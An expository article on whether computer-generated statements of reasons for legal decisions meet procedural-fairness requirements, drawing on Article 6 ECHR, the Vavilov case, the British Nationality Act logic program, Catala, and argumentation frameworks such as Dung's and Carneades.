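# Machine-generated justifications for legal decisions and the requirements of procedural fairness

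## What does a fair procedure require a decision-maker to explain?

A machine-generated justification is a statement of reasons for a legal decision that a computer program has written or helped to write. The decision may be a court's judgment, a public authority's refusal of a benefit, or an award by an arbitrator, a private judge chosen by the parties to a dispute. In the 1980s, researchers were already building programs that applied legal rules. More recently, judges have begun to ask chatbots for help with the reasoning itself. *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (Hendrickx, 2024) cites a UNESCO survey of judges in more than 90 countries. Over 40% of the judges used algorithmic systems in their work, and between 6 and 9% used ChatGPT or another chatbot daily or weekly.

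The law on reasons developed around human decision-makers. A human judge normally does the thinking, writes the reasons and bears responsibility for the decision. Lawyers seldom had to say which of these they cared about before programs made it possible to separate them.

### The elements of a fair procedure

Procedural fairness means that an impartial decision-maker hears the parties before deciding, and that the parties can understand and challenge the decision. Some countries call it due process or natural justice. It concerns how a decision is made, not whether the result is right. In Europe its best-known source is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024), a digest of the court's rulings in civil cases, states that the article guarantees only procedural fairness,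 so a party who had a proper hearing and lost cannot use it to reargue the case.

The first of five recurring elements is that a party must have notice of the case to answer. Under Article 6 this covers all the evidence and observations before the court, including opinions that the court obtained on its own initiative and opinions from state bodies that do not bind it. A court may not withhold them to save time. The same reasoning seems to entitle a party to see a program's assessment of the case if the judge has one on file, though the rulings behind the rule concern opinions from people and institutions. A court also may not decide a case on its own legal theory without warning the parties. In *Ben Amamou v. Italy* (2023), a man injured in a traffic accident lost in Italy's highest civil court on a legal ground that neither the lower courts nor his opponent had mentioned, and the Strasbourg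 court found a breach.

The party must also have an oral hearing at some level of the court system, unless exceptional circumstances justify doing without one. Such circumstances can include disputes that involve only legal or highly technical questions. The decision-maker must be impartial, which the European Court of Human Rights assesses with two tests. Under the first, the court considers whether the decision-maker is personally prejudiced, and presumes there is no prejudice until someone proves it. Under the second, it considers whether the tribunal offers enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about its impartiality, so appearances also matter.

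The remaining elements are reasons and a route of challenge, which may be an appeal to a higher court or judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public authority acted lawfully. A right of appeal is of little use to someone who does not know what to appeal against. Reasons also support the other elements, since they are often the only evidence a party has that the judge listened.

### What reasons are for

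The fullest recent account of what a decision-maker must explain is the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian spies. The Court used the case to restate how Canadian judges should review public authorities' decisions, and it made the authority's written reasons the main focus of that review.

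On this account, writing reasons makes officials examine their own thinking, an effect that the Canadian judge Robert Sharpe calls the "discipline of reasons". Reasons also explain to the people affected how and why the decision was made, and show them that someone considered their arguments. They protect against arbitrary power and the appearance of it, and give a reviewing court something to review. Hendrickx adds that the losing party needs reasons to decide whether an appeal is worthwhile, and that the public can see from them that the judge followed legal principles and not a private preference. Most judges never face an election, so their accountability, she argues, comes from explaining their decisions.

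A program can serve some of these purposes more easily than others. A losing party considering an appeal needs to know the ground for the decision, and whether a person or a program wrote it down matters little. But drafting reasons disciplines only the person who does it, so an official who makes up her mind and then has a program write the supporting paragraphs avoids that discipline. Hendrickx suggests that a chatbot could instead make judges think harder, if they tested their reasoning on it as they might on a colleague. This would require judges to have done some reasoning of their own first.

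### How much the law demands

How much a court must explain varies with the case. Article 6 does not require a court to answer every argument in detail, but an argument that could decide the case needs a specific and express reply. An appeal court may adopt the lower court's reasons if it actually addressed the essential issues. In *Hansen v. Norway* (2014), an appeal court refused to hear an appeal and explained this only by repeating the procedural code's wording that the appeal clearly would not succeed. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was not enough. The duty also covers some decisions made during a case. For example, a court that declines to refer a question of European Union law to the Union's own court must normally explain why, as the European Court of Human Rights' *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal* (2026) sets out.

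Hendrickx describes the Article 6 duty as a formal one, in that the court must give reasons whether or not they are correct. This is nearly right, but reasons that rest on a manifest error of fact or law can still amount to what the Strasbourg judges call a denial of justice. She also writes that common-law countries have no general duty of this kind for court decisions, though English judges have come close to creating one. In *Flannery* (1999), which appears in 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision*, the Court of Appeal ruled that a judge must explain why he reached his decision, except in magistrates' courts and in summary matters such as orders on legal costs.

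Under *Vavilov*, a public authority's duty to give reasons depends on the circumstances. Canadian courts look at five factors in particular: the nature of the decision and the process behind it, the statutory scheme, the importance of the decision to the person affected, that person's legitimate expectations, and the authority's choice of procedure. Written reasons tend to be necessary where the person had a right to participate, where a refusal would seriously affect them, or where there is a right of appeal. If the decision threatens someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the reasons must reflect those stakes. Where the law requires reasons and the authority gives none, the court will generally cancel the decision and send the matter back.

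The Supreme Court of Canada held that an authority must justify its decision, through its reasons, to the people it affects; it is not enough "for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". Reviewing judges may read the reasons in light of the file and should not expect perfection, but as a rule they may not supply better reasons to rescue a decision that has a fundamental gap. An authority may not send someone an inadequate letter and later defend itself with internal records that the person never saw. Reciting the statute, summarising the arguments and announcing a conclusion is usually inadequate too. This matters for machine-generated justifications because text in that form is easy to generate and looks like reasoning.

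Even in Canada, many administrative decisions do not require formal reasons. The reviewing court then looks for the rationale in the record, and if it finds none, it can do little more than examine the outcome.

Arbitration goes further and lets the parties agree to do without reasons. UNCITRAL (1985), the United Nations commission on trade law, drafted a model statute that requires an award to state its reasons unless the parties have agreed otherwise or the award merely records their settlement. The *English Arbitration Act 1996* has the same rule. Under the 2002 terms of the London Maritime Arbitrators Association (LMAA), awards often came without reasons because a party had to ask for them in advance. The 2021 terms reverse the default. Parties who still opt out receive a confidential outline of the reasons, which is not part of the award, and they lose the right to appeal to the court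 on points of law. Parties who give up reasons therefore also give up some review. Two shipping companies can sensibly agree to that, but a benefit claimant has made no such agreement with the state.

### Trace, justification and faithful account

The ambiguity of the word "explanation" predates computers. Laffranque (2018), in *(Just) Give Me a Reason …*, points out that "judicial reasoning" means both the process by which a judge reaches a result and the written account of it in the judgment. With programs, it helps to distinguish three things. A trace records the steps a program took to reach its output. A justification is an argument that the result is legally correct, whether or not it describes how the result came about. A faithful account states reasons that match what produced the result.

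For example, a statute might grant a housing allowance to people with savings below 16,000 euros, and an office might turn down a claimant who has 19,000.

Suppose the office used a large statistical model and stored every calculation. It would have a complete trace, but the claimant would have neither a justification nor a faithful account, because nobody can tell from millions of multiplications which consideration decided her claim, and the statute appears nowhere in the log. Now suppose the office kept no log and sent her a letter citing the savings limit. The letter is a sound justification, because the facts are right and the law does require a refusal. But it is not faithful if the model in fact rejected her because of her postcode and gave her savings no weight. If the office instead admitted that her postcode was the reason, she would have a faithful account, but it would give no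 legal ground for the refusal and there would still be no log.

All three can coincide, as when a program compares her savings with the limit, logs the comparison and prints it beside the relevant section of the statute. But a reader who has only one of them may wrongly assume that the others are present too.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that justification is enough for fairness. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which are what moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They observe that appeal judges consider normative reasons. An appeal judge examines the trial judge's stated grounds for error and does not ask what actually moved the trial judge, who may not know either. They think software that claims to reveal a complex model's motivating reasons usually fails.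 One popular method, LIME, fits a simple linear formula that agrees with the model around one person's case, then presents the formula's terms as the explanation, for example that a higher income would have got the person the loan. Another applicant would need a different formula, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but cannot follow it everywhere. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu conclude that it is better to ask whether the system is reliable and its decisions are justifiable.

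This is a convincing description of the ordinary appeal, but it fits less well with *Vavilov*. The Canadian judges also start from the written reasons, but they held that an otherwise reasonable outcome cannot stand if the authority reached it on an improper basis, and that the record may expose an improper motive even when there are no reasons. Babic and colleagues allow an exception for extreme cases, such as evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, but this weakens their argument more than they suggest. Appeal courts can leave motives unexamined because they presume good faith unless the evidence goes against it. Unlike a judge, a program has taken no oath and has no reputation to lose, so confidence that its stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision has to come from evidence about how it works.

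Their kind of justification also differs from the kind a court owes a litigant. It concerns whether a system distributes benefits and harms in an ethically acceptable way, but a claimant may accept that the system is fair overall and still want to know why she lost. Their argument does not favour machine-written reasons either, since they regard justification as moral reasoning and are sceptical of attempts to automate it.

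### The programs and the tests

Three kinds of program produce legal justifications. A rule-based system applies legal rules written out as explicit conditions and conclusions, and its trace can serve as the first draft of a justification. An argumentation-based system builds arguments for and against a result and computes which of them survive attack, so it can also show why the losing side's arguments failed. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces both its answer and its stated reasons as text. It can easily write fluent justifications, but it is much harder to establish whether they are faithful. Hybrid systems combine a language model with explicit rules or formal arguments.

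Any of these can work as decision support, which recommends or drafts while a person formally decides, or can issue the decision itself. Hendrickx, writing in 2024, did not expect European courts to hand over judgments entirely in the foreseeable future, partly because the systems could not justify their results in clear terms. The distinction between decision support and automated decisions matters a great deal in law, since some statutes give people a right to an explanation only when the decision is automated. The line is less sharp in practice, because a system whose every recommendation is approved by an official is formally decision support but comes close to making the decision itself.

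The requirements of fair procedure yield four tests for any such system, wherever it stands on that line:

1. Can the party understand the reasons? They must mean something to the person who lost, which neither a log file nor a recital of the statute does.
2. Can the party contest them? The reasons must identify the facts and rules on which the result turned, specifically enough for the party to answer them or to appeal.
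3. Can the party trust that they are faithful? If the stated ground was not the operative one, the party will spend the appeal attacking the wrong target, and an improper ground may escape review altogether.
4. Can the party find someone answerable? A person or an authority must own the decision, defend it and correct it when it is wrong. For judges, the principle of non-delegation adds that the person appointed to decide must personally exercise the judgment.

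## How does a rule-based system justify its conclusion?

A rule-based system can justify its result by listing the conditions it found satisfied. In the best-known example in law, Fariba Sadri translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic in 1983, without expert legal help (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, 1986).

The Act created several new classes of citizenship and took effect on 1 January 1983. The programmers chose it because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and too new for any court to have interpreted it. They translated it into about 500 rules and got about 150 of them, covering how citizenship is acquired, to run on a microcomputer. They wanted to find out whether Prolog, a programming language based on logic, could express legislation, and never intended officials to use the program.

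### Section 1(1) as a rule

A Prolog program consists of rules, each with a single conclusion and any number of conditions:

> A if B1 and B2 and … Bn

A rule without conditions is simply a fact, such as "Maria is Clara's mother".

Under section 1(1) of the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983 is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother was a British citizen or was settled in the country. "Settled" means, roughly, living there with no time limit on the right to stay. Slightly reworded, the programmers' rule looks like this:

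```
A    x becomes a citizen on day d under section 1(1)
     if
B1   x's birthplace is the UK
B2   and d is x's date of birth
B3   and d is 1 January 1983 or later
B4   and x has a qualifying parent on day d
```

Two more rules define a qualifying parent, one for parents who are citizens and one for those who are settled. Another two state that a mother is a parent and that a father is a parent, which the drafter of a statute would take for granted.

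Suppose Clara was born in Leeds on 10 May 1983. Her mother, Maria, is settled in the UK but is not a British citizen. Her father is a foreign student who is neither settled in the UK nor a British citizen. An official wants to know whether Clara was a British citizen on 1 February 1984.

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To prove A, it must prove each of the Bs, so it looks for rules or facts that establish each one. When it has none, an attached program called APES prompts the user for the answer. Prolog tries the available routes in the order the programmers wrote them. In Clara's case, it first looks for a parent who is a citizen, finds none, and then proves the conclusion through Maria's settlement.

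A user who wonders about the point of a question can type "why" and see the chain of rules that led to it. After the answer, typing "how" brings up the rule that the program applied and the conditions it found satisfied, one level at a time. With every level unfolded, the explanation of Clara's citizenship is a proof tree:

```
Clara is a British citizen on 1 February 1984, under section 1(1)
├─ Clara is alive on 1 February 1984                  [user]
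├─ Clara became a citizen on 10 May 1983, under section 1(1)
│  ├─ Clara's birthplace is the UK                    [user]
│  ├─ Clara's date of birth is 10 May 1983            [user]
│  ├─ 10 May 1983 is not before 1 January 1983        [calculated]
│  └─ Clara has a qualifying parent on 10 May 1983
│     ├─ Maria is a parent of Clara
│     │  └─ Maria is Clara's mother                   [user]
│     └─ Maria is settled in the UK on 10 May 1983    [section 50 rules]
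├─ 1 February 1984 is not before 10 May 1983          [calculated]
└─ Clara has not ceased to be a citizen               [no proof that she has]
```

This is a trace, a justification and a faithful account. Its lines are the steps the program took, and most of them correspond to something in the Act. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can identify the line that is wrong and challenge it, for instance with evidence that Maria's permission to stay had a time limit.

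However, a proof tree exists only for a conclusion that the program has proved. If Maria had not been settled, the program would have failed to prove the conclusion and answered no, without a proof tree. Yet people need reasons most when an authority turns them down. *Argument-Based Explanation of the British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Bench-Capon, Coenen and Orton, 1993), which rebuilds part of the program, gives the example of a man called Mario. To explain why Mario was not born in the UK, a program of this type reports that it could not prove he was. A good explanation would be that he was born in Italy.

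### Foundlings and unproved facts

"Unless the contrary is shown", section 1(2) of the Act treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK as born there after the Act took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or settled.

The programmers expressed "unless" using negation as failure, which treats a statement as false whenever every attempt to prove it fails. This suits most exceptions well, because if nobody can show that an exception covers Clara, it is natural to assume that it does not. But it is safe only if the program has all the relevant facts and law. Logicians call the assumption that it does the closed-world assumption.

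The foundling rule was harder because it contains two negatives: the baby is a citizen if it is *not* shown that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. Suppose a passer-by finds a newborn outside a hospital on 12 June 1983, and nobody knows who the parents are. If Prolog treats both negatives as failure to prove, it goes wrong as follows:

1. It tries to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, and fails because it knows of no parent at all.
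2. It concludes from this failure that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. It now takes "the contrary" as shown, and refuses to conclude that the baby is a citizen.

The Act requires the opposite result. The outer "not" can mean failure to prove, but the inner one must mean that someone has established that the parents do not qualify. So the programmers replaced the inner negatives with positive statements that the program searches for: that the baby was born abroad, that the birth took place before 1983, or that both parents are known and neither qualifies. For the baby at the hospital, all three searches fail, and the program correctly concludes that the baby is a citizen.

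The repair was incomplete because, to prove that a known parent does not qualify, the program would have needed rules for when a person is not a citizen and not settled. The Act contains too many routes to citizenship and settlement for anyone to write such rules in practice. The program therefore asks the user, a solution that Sergot and colleagues themselves call "not entirely satisfactory".

Bench-Capon and colleagues' version had the user enter the birthplace as "unknown" and a parent as "missing". This separates a fact that someone has tried and failed to discover from one that nobody has asked about yet. The difference matters to the person affected by the decision, because the reliability of a conclusion drawn from a failed search depends on how good the search was. Their printed rule applies only if the birthplace is unknown, so it would exclude a baby born in a British hospital and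 abandoned there by a mother whom nobody can identify, although the Act seems to cover such a baby.

Later facts can also overturn conclusions of this kind. If the police trace both parents and neither qualifies, the program no longer finds that the child is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the Act does not provide for this situation, which its drafters do not seem to have foreseen. In legal terms, "unless the contrary is shown" sets a burden of proof, which argumentation-based systems can represent directly.

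### What the programmers added

The Act does not give the date on which a foundling becomes a citizen. Since the law treats the baby as if section 1(1) applied, the natural answer is the date of birth, but nobody is likely to know a foundling's exact date of birth. The programmers instead used the day on which someone finds the baby. They considered this a reasonable approximation, because a newborn cannot have gone undiscovered for long, and noted that the rule would be easy to change.

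The programmers' choice of date is harmless, but the explanation does not show that they made one. A user who types "how" sees that the baby acquired citizenship on 12 June 1983 "by sect. 1.2", which suggests that the Act sets the date. The programmers made a similar assumption for ordinary births, where the Act also does not say when the child becomes a citizen.

Other additions came from reading further into the Act. Section 1(3) lets some children register as citizens if they did not become citizens under the first two subsections, so the programmers had to revise every rule to record the section it relied on. Under later sections, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. "Parent of x" therefore had to become "parent of x on a certain date" throughout. Where the Act refers to someone who would have become a citizen "but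 for his having died", the programmers worked out what the drafters must have meant and wrote separate rules for people who had died.

Sergot and colleagues compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. One can prove that a theorem follows from the axioms, but one cannot justify the axioms themselves as rigorously. Likewise, a proof tree used as a statement of reasons guarantees that the conclusion follows from the program's rules, but not that those rules are the law.

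### Vague conditions

The Act contains open-textured terms that it does not define, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The programmers' simplest way to handle such a term was to assume that the vague condition holds and state that assumption in the answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

A conditional answer shows where the program's reasoning stops, but it leaves the most contestable part of the decision to someone else. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, makes this point in its assessment of the program, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*. Only courts and tribunals can authoritatively settle the meaning of the terms it leaves open, and the program contains no case law, so a user who supplies her own reading may get a result that a court would reject.

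Bench-Capon (1994), who had worked on benefits legislation at the Department of Health and Social Security, explains in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS* that drafters often use vague terms on purpose. One British benefit went to married women who were too ill for paid work and for "a substantial amount of their normal household duties". The drafters wanted to leave room for individual circumstances, and nobody wanted to define household duties. Officials then treated similar claimants very differently. A tribunal settled on a more generous interpretation than was intended by the policymakers, who then had the law changed. A program that asked each official whether the duties were "substantial" would have reproduced the inconsistency and printed an equally clear proof tree for each decision.

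Bench-Capon goes further, arguing that even a seemingly clear condition, such as being over 65 or resident in the UK, needs the agreement of the person with authority to decide the case. Answering yes to such a question is a separate legal decision. An adjudicator's answers therefore decide the claim, while the answers of a claimant's adviser, and the conclusion the system draws from them, only predict what the adjudicator will think, even if the proof tree is identical.

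This is consistent with the principle of non-delegation, since the program leaves the judgment to a person. But the tree records only that somebody answered yes. If an authority refused Peter citizenship and explained the decisive point only as "good character: no", it would have given a conclusion without reasons.

### Proof or argument

A proof tree can be a poor explanation even when every line in it is correct. Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery (1991), in *Argument-based explanation of logic programs*, objected that users get a proof when they need an argument. A proof cites premises from which the conclusion follows and treats them all alike, whereas an argument presents enough of the reasoning to convince a particular audience and leaves out what that audience already accepts.

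One example is a rule that a man over 70 is old unless he is Tibetan, which assumes that Tibetans live exceptionally long. Asked why John is old, a program using this rule answers that he is a man, that he is 80, that 80 is greater than 70, and that it cannot show that he is Tibetan. Most people would be content to hear that John is 80, and nobody would mention Tibet without some reason to think he came from there.

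The program cannot make that selection, because Prolog records only that all the conditions must hold, and not why each is there. The remedy was to have the programmer label every condition with its role, using a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In Toulmin's scheme, data support a claim, and a general rule called a warrant licenses the step from one to the other. Backing supports the warrant, for example by giving its source, and a rebuttal states when the warrant does not apply. The labels fit the rule about old age as follows:

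| Condition | Label | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| X is a man | class | Context in which the warrant applies |
| X's age is A | data | Data supporting the claim |
| A is greater than 70 | condition | Part of the warrant |
| X is not Tibetan | qualification | Rebuttal, which matters only in unusual cases |

The program searches for a proof in the usual way but sorts the premises by label before presenting them. The explanation can then begin with John's age, continue with the general rule, and give the premise about Tibetans only to readers who want to know about exceptions.

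In 1993 Bench-Capon, Coenen and Orton applied this labelling to the opening sections of the Nationality Act. Their test case was Danny, who was born in the UK in April 1973 and applied for registration as a citizen in August 1985. The old "how" explanation listed his entitlement and his application together without distinguishing their roles, and it included the sum "1983 = 1973 + 10" from the proof that he was at least ten. With the labels, the user could choose from a menu of short questions. "Why?" produced the application, which fixed the date of his citizenship. "Presupposing?" produced his entitlement to register, and "unless?" produced the exception for people who have spent too long abroad. The sum no longer appeared because the programmers had labelled it as internal.

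This is clearly easier to follow, but the evidence is a comparison of these two explanations, not a trial with users. The labels also depend on the programmer's judgment, and the 1993 team admitted that they needed a more principled way to choose between "class" and "data". Keeping exceptions in the background works for John, but if an authority refused Danny because of his absences, the exception would be the entire reason and should come first.

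Neither explanation of Danny's case reveals that the printed rule omits a condition about the date of birth. The right to register after ten years' residence belongs to people born in the UK after the Act took effect, and Danny was born almost ten years earlier. He would almost certainly have become a citizen automatically on 1 January 1983 under a different section. The mistake harmed nobody because the system was only an illustration, but the same kind of error in deployed code can affect thousands of people. A missing condition leaves no line in the proof tree, so the user can find it only by comparing the rule with the statute, and a citation to the section helps her do that.

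### Leith's attack

All of this assumes that a set of rules can represent the law, which Leith (1986) denied in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. He argued that there are no clear cases to which a program could simply apply a rule, and gave examples of seemingly clear cases that courts had decided in unexpected ways. He also argued that legal sources support competing interpretations and that rules have unwritten exceptions, so a program built from the statute alone would contain only "paper rules".

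The dispute became heated, and in April 1987 Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial College group, published an article about it in *The Guardian*. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) concedes that his tone at the time was "perhaps less measured than it might otherwise have been". He also reports that Sergot, in a later portrait of Kowalski, thought Leith was wrong on most or all points.

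Kowalski and Sergot take a more measured position in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They thought that a program with one fixed interpretation of a statute could help with the routine administration of complicated law. For advising citizens or testing a bill, they preferred programs that hold several interpretations, including conflicting ones. Here they accept part of Leith's case. A citizen in dispute with an authority needs to know that another reading exists, which a single proof tree does not show.

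Bench-Capon gave the most detailed defence in 1994, though he was answering Robert Moles, a legal theorist and colleague of Leith's who had made a similar complaint. Bench-Capon observes that a rule in a program is only a licence to draw a conclusion. A rule could, for example, award a benefit whenever the judge thinks the claimant deserves it. Such a program would be nearly useless, but it shows that writing law as rules does not commit anyone to the view that law applies itself. The rules identify the issues for people to decide. He concludes that Moles's arguments have force "only against naive rule based systems, used naively", and allows that the original Nationality Act program may have been one.

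This reply works, but it makes the fairness of a rule-based decision depend on users who treat each question as a legal decision, and a busy official may treat it as a box to tick. Leith says that supposedly working legal expert systems usually turn out to be little more than a list of such boxes, which is a fair warning about how people use these programs. His claim that there are no clear cases is much less convincing. A court could in principle find a surprising reason to doubt Clara's citizenship, but an authority that handles thousands of births like hers has to treat most of them as clear, with or without a computer.

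Leith also quotes Kowalski's 2001 admission that logic programming had failed to live up to its most ambitious promises. The quoted passage is about its failure to displace general-purpose languages such as Java, which has little bearing on whether logic can represent a statute.

### Exceptions in Catala

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) returned to the project with a narrower aim in *Catala*, which introduces a programming language of that name. They cover only law that amounts to a calculation, such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, and leave out questions of good character. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together and put the code for each paragraph directly beneath its text.

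The language handles exceptions the way statutes do. Legislators normally state a general rule and modify it later, sometimes several pages on. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, for example, exempts the profit from selling one's main home if the seller has owned and lived in it for two of the past five years. A later paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000. The next one raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples filing jointly if at least one spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither has used the exemption in the past two years.

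In Prolog the programmer would write the exception into the general rule as a "not". In Catala it stays separate, and the word "exception" marks it as having priority over the general rule. The compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, then gathers the general rule and its exceptions into one expression, called a default term:

> ⟨ e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c ⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the condition for the general rule, and c is the general rule's result. The program evaluates the exceptions first and then proceeds as follows:

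- If exactly one exception produces a value, that value is the result.
- If two or more produce a value, the program stops with a conflict error.
- If none does and j is true, the result is c.
- If none does and j is false, the result is empty.

An exception can itself be a default term, so exceptions can have exceptions. With P standing for the conditions on married couples, the cap on the exemption becomes:

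> ⟨ ⟨ | P :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

For a couple who meet the conditions and make a profit of $400,000, the inner term produces $500,000, so the whole profit is free of tax. For a single seller with the same profit, P is false and the inner term is empty, so the program applies the general rule and $150,000 remains taxable. An empty result inside an expression means only that the exception does not apply, but at the outermost level it becomes an error because there is no other rule left to apply.

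If the programmer had left out the word "exception", both caps would apply to the couple and the program would stop with a conflict error. Merigoux and colleagues consider this the right outcome, because two applicable definitions with no order of priority indicate a programmer's mistake or a serious flaw in the law. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), which proposes to build on Catala, goes further and treats a conflict as a sign of ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a sign of a gap. That will sometimes be correct, but a forgotten keyword produces the same error as an ambiguous statute, and only someone who reads the code beside the law can tell which caused it.

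When two rules conflict, a program that stops is usually better for the person affected than one that picks a rule without reporting it, since a hidden choice is very hard to challenge. Catala also makes some of the programmers' own choices visible. For instance, it has no built-in notion of a year, so the programmers interpreted the two years of residence in section 121 as 730 days, and that figure appears right below the statute's words.

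### Contradictions and missing facts

*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that helps police forces determine whether European law allows them to process or share certain data. An error message is of little use to an official who has to act. When the prototype's rules fail to produce an answer, its response depends on why they failed.

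The programmers turn each article of the law into two rules. One tests whether the article applies to the situation, and the other tests whether the situation meets the article's conditions. They also classify each article as a permission, a prohibition, an obligation or a freedom not to act. The system collects all the articles whose conditions the situation meets and combines them. If they are compatible, the case is decided, and the official receives the result and the legal provisions behind it. For example, an obligation and a permission are compatible and together count as an obligation.

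If the articles conflict, as when one permits what another prohibits, the case is contradictory. The system shows the official the conflicting rules and prompts them to choose which should prevail. It applies that choice provisionally and forwards it to an expert for approval. This is more helpful than only reporting the conflict, but the official making the choice works for the police force that wants the data.

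The third outcome is an indecisive case, in which at least one article applies but the situation doesn't meet the conditions of any of them. The system then tries to identify the missing facts. It turns each applicable article into a decision tree, with one condition at each branching point, and follows the branches that match the facts it has. For example, Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive allows the police to process sensitive data, such as health records, only if this is strictly necessary and there are safeguards for the person concerned. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has made public.

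A simple version of the method stops at the first unmet condition. The official might supply proof of necessity, run the system again, and only then learn that she also needs a legal authorisation. The improved version records the unmet condition, removes it and anything that depends on it from the rule, and repeats the test on the remainder until no unmet conditions are left. It can then list all the missing facts at once.

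This comes closer than a proof tree to what a person needs after a refusal, because it identifies what would have to change. But the older problem of unproved facts remains. The system checks whether the file records the processing as necessary, so it cannot distinguish a "no" from a missing answer. A default rule can also hide the missing information. Article 10 allows processing "only" under its conditions, so the programmers added a rule that prohibits processing sensitive data unless those conditions are met. Under the rules as printed, this prohibition applies when the file has no entry on necessity, so the system would report the case as decided without requesting one.

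Bouche-Pillon and colleagues have so far tested the system only as a proof of concept, using rules they extracted by hand. Its questions go only to the official who entered the case. A person may know better than the police whether she made her own health data public, but the system has no step for asking her.

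## How does a program justify a result when legal arguments conflict?

Catala stops when rules conflict, but a court has to decide which rule prevails and cannot leave that choice to one of the parties. Its judgment must also explain why one side's arguments beat the other's, so an argumentation-based system starts from the parties' disagreement.

Most of these systems build on a theory that Dung (1995) developed in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* to make precise an old saying about quarrels, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

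### Computing which arguments survive

A framework in Dung's sense is a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. The calculation does not depend on the arguments' content.

Suppose a seller sues for the price of a printing press. The buyer refuses to pay because the seller told her the press was two years old, when it was nine. The dispute contains three arguments:

- **A:** The price is due under the contract.
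- **B:** The buyer rescinded (cancelled) the contract for misrepresentation. B attacks A.
- **C:** The buyer had already affirmed the contract, because she learned the true age and went on using the press for three months. C attacks B.

A set of arguments defends an argument X if it attacks everything that attacks X. Dung writes F(S) for all the arguments that a set S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S, meaning that it contains exactly the arguments it defends. To find it in a finite framework, the program starts with the empty set and applies F until nothing changes:

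```
F(∅)      = {C}       nothing attacks C
F({C})    = {A, C}    C attacks B, the only attacker of A
F({A, C}) = {A, C}    no change, so the procedure ends
```

Argument C stands, so B is defeated and A is accepted again, which argumentation theorists call reinstatement. The seller therefore wins, and it makes sense to explain the result by following the same steps in order.

Now the buyer's foreman testifies that the buyer learned the true age only on the day she rescinded. This is argument D. It contradicts C, which rests on the claim by the seller's sales representative that he told her three months earlier. C and D attack each other, so every argument in the dispute now has an attacker. F(∅) is therefore empty, and the procedure ends without accepting any argument.

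Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no internal conflict and defend all their members. The two here are {A, C}, which is the seller's case, and {B, D}, which is the buyer's. They describe the dispute reasonably well but do not decide whether the buyer has to pay.

The program needs something more to resolve the conflict, such as a preference between the witnesses. If the judge believes the representative, D's attack on C fails and the result is {A, C} again. If she believes the foreman, C's attack on D fails and the result is {B, D}. If she cannot decide between them, the program needs a rule for who bears the burden of proof.

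### Building the arguments from rules

Dung's theory takes the arguments and attacks as given, so someone has to supply them. Structured systems construct them from rules and facts. One of the best known is ASPIC+, which Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, used to build software for the Dutch police. It has strict rules, whose conclusions always follow, and defeasible rules, whose conclusions usually follow. The seller's and buyer's arguments need four defeasible rules:

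```
r1  contract and delivery                        ⇒ price is due
r2  false statement and notice of rescission     ⇒ contract is rescinded
r3  buyer knew the truth and kept using the press ⇒ contract is affirmed
r4  a witness says that X                        ⇒ X
```

The program chains these rules together, starting from the facts on file, and then looks for conflicts. An argument can attack another argument's premise, its conclusion, or the step between them. B attacks a step. The buyer accepts that there was a contract and a delivery, but denies that r1 still applies after a rescission. C attacks r2 in the same way. D contradicts C's intermediate conclusion that the buyer knew the truth.

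The program then runs Dung's procedure on the arguments and attacks. The result is more informative than the empty set above, because ASPIC+ treats each undisputed fact as a separate argument, which stays in the result. The judge can see that the parties agree about the contract, the delivery and the three months of use, and that the whole case depends on when the buyer learned the age of the press.

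### Proof standards in Carneades

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) objected in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* that the usual systems ignore procedure. Whether a court should accept a claim depends on who has to prove it, how convincingly, and whether the other side has disputed it. Their program, Carneades, gives every claim its own proof standard and distinguishes three kinds of premise. The party making an argument must support its ordinary premises. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and an exception matters only once there is enough support for it.

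In the dispute over the press, rescission is an exception to the seller's claim, and affirmation is an exception to rescission. The representative's testimony is an argument for affirmation and the foreman's is an argument against it. If neither outranks the other, the outcome depends on the standard for affirmation:

| Standard | Requirement | Affirmation accepted? | Price due? |
|---|---|---|---|
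| Scintilla of evidence | At least one sound argument in favour | yes | yes |
| Best argument | An argument in favour that outranks every argument against | no | no |
| Dialectical validity | An argument in favour and no sound argument against | no | no |
| Reversed burden | No argument against that outranks the best one in favour | yes | yes |

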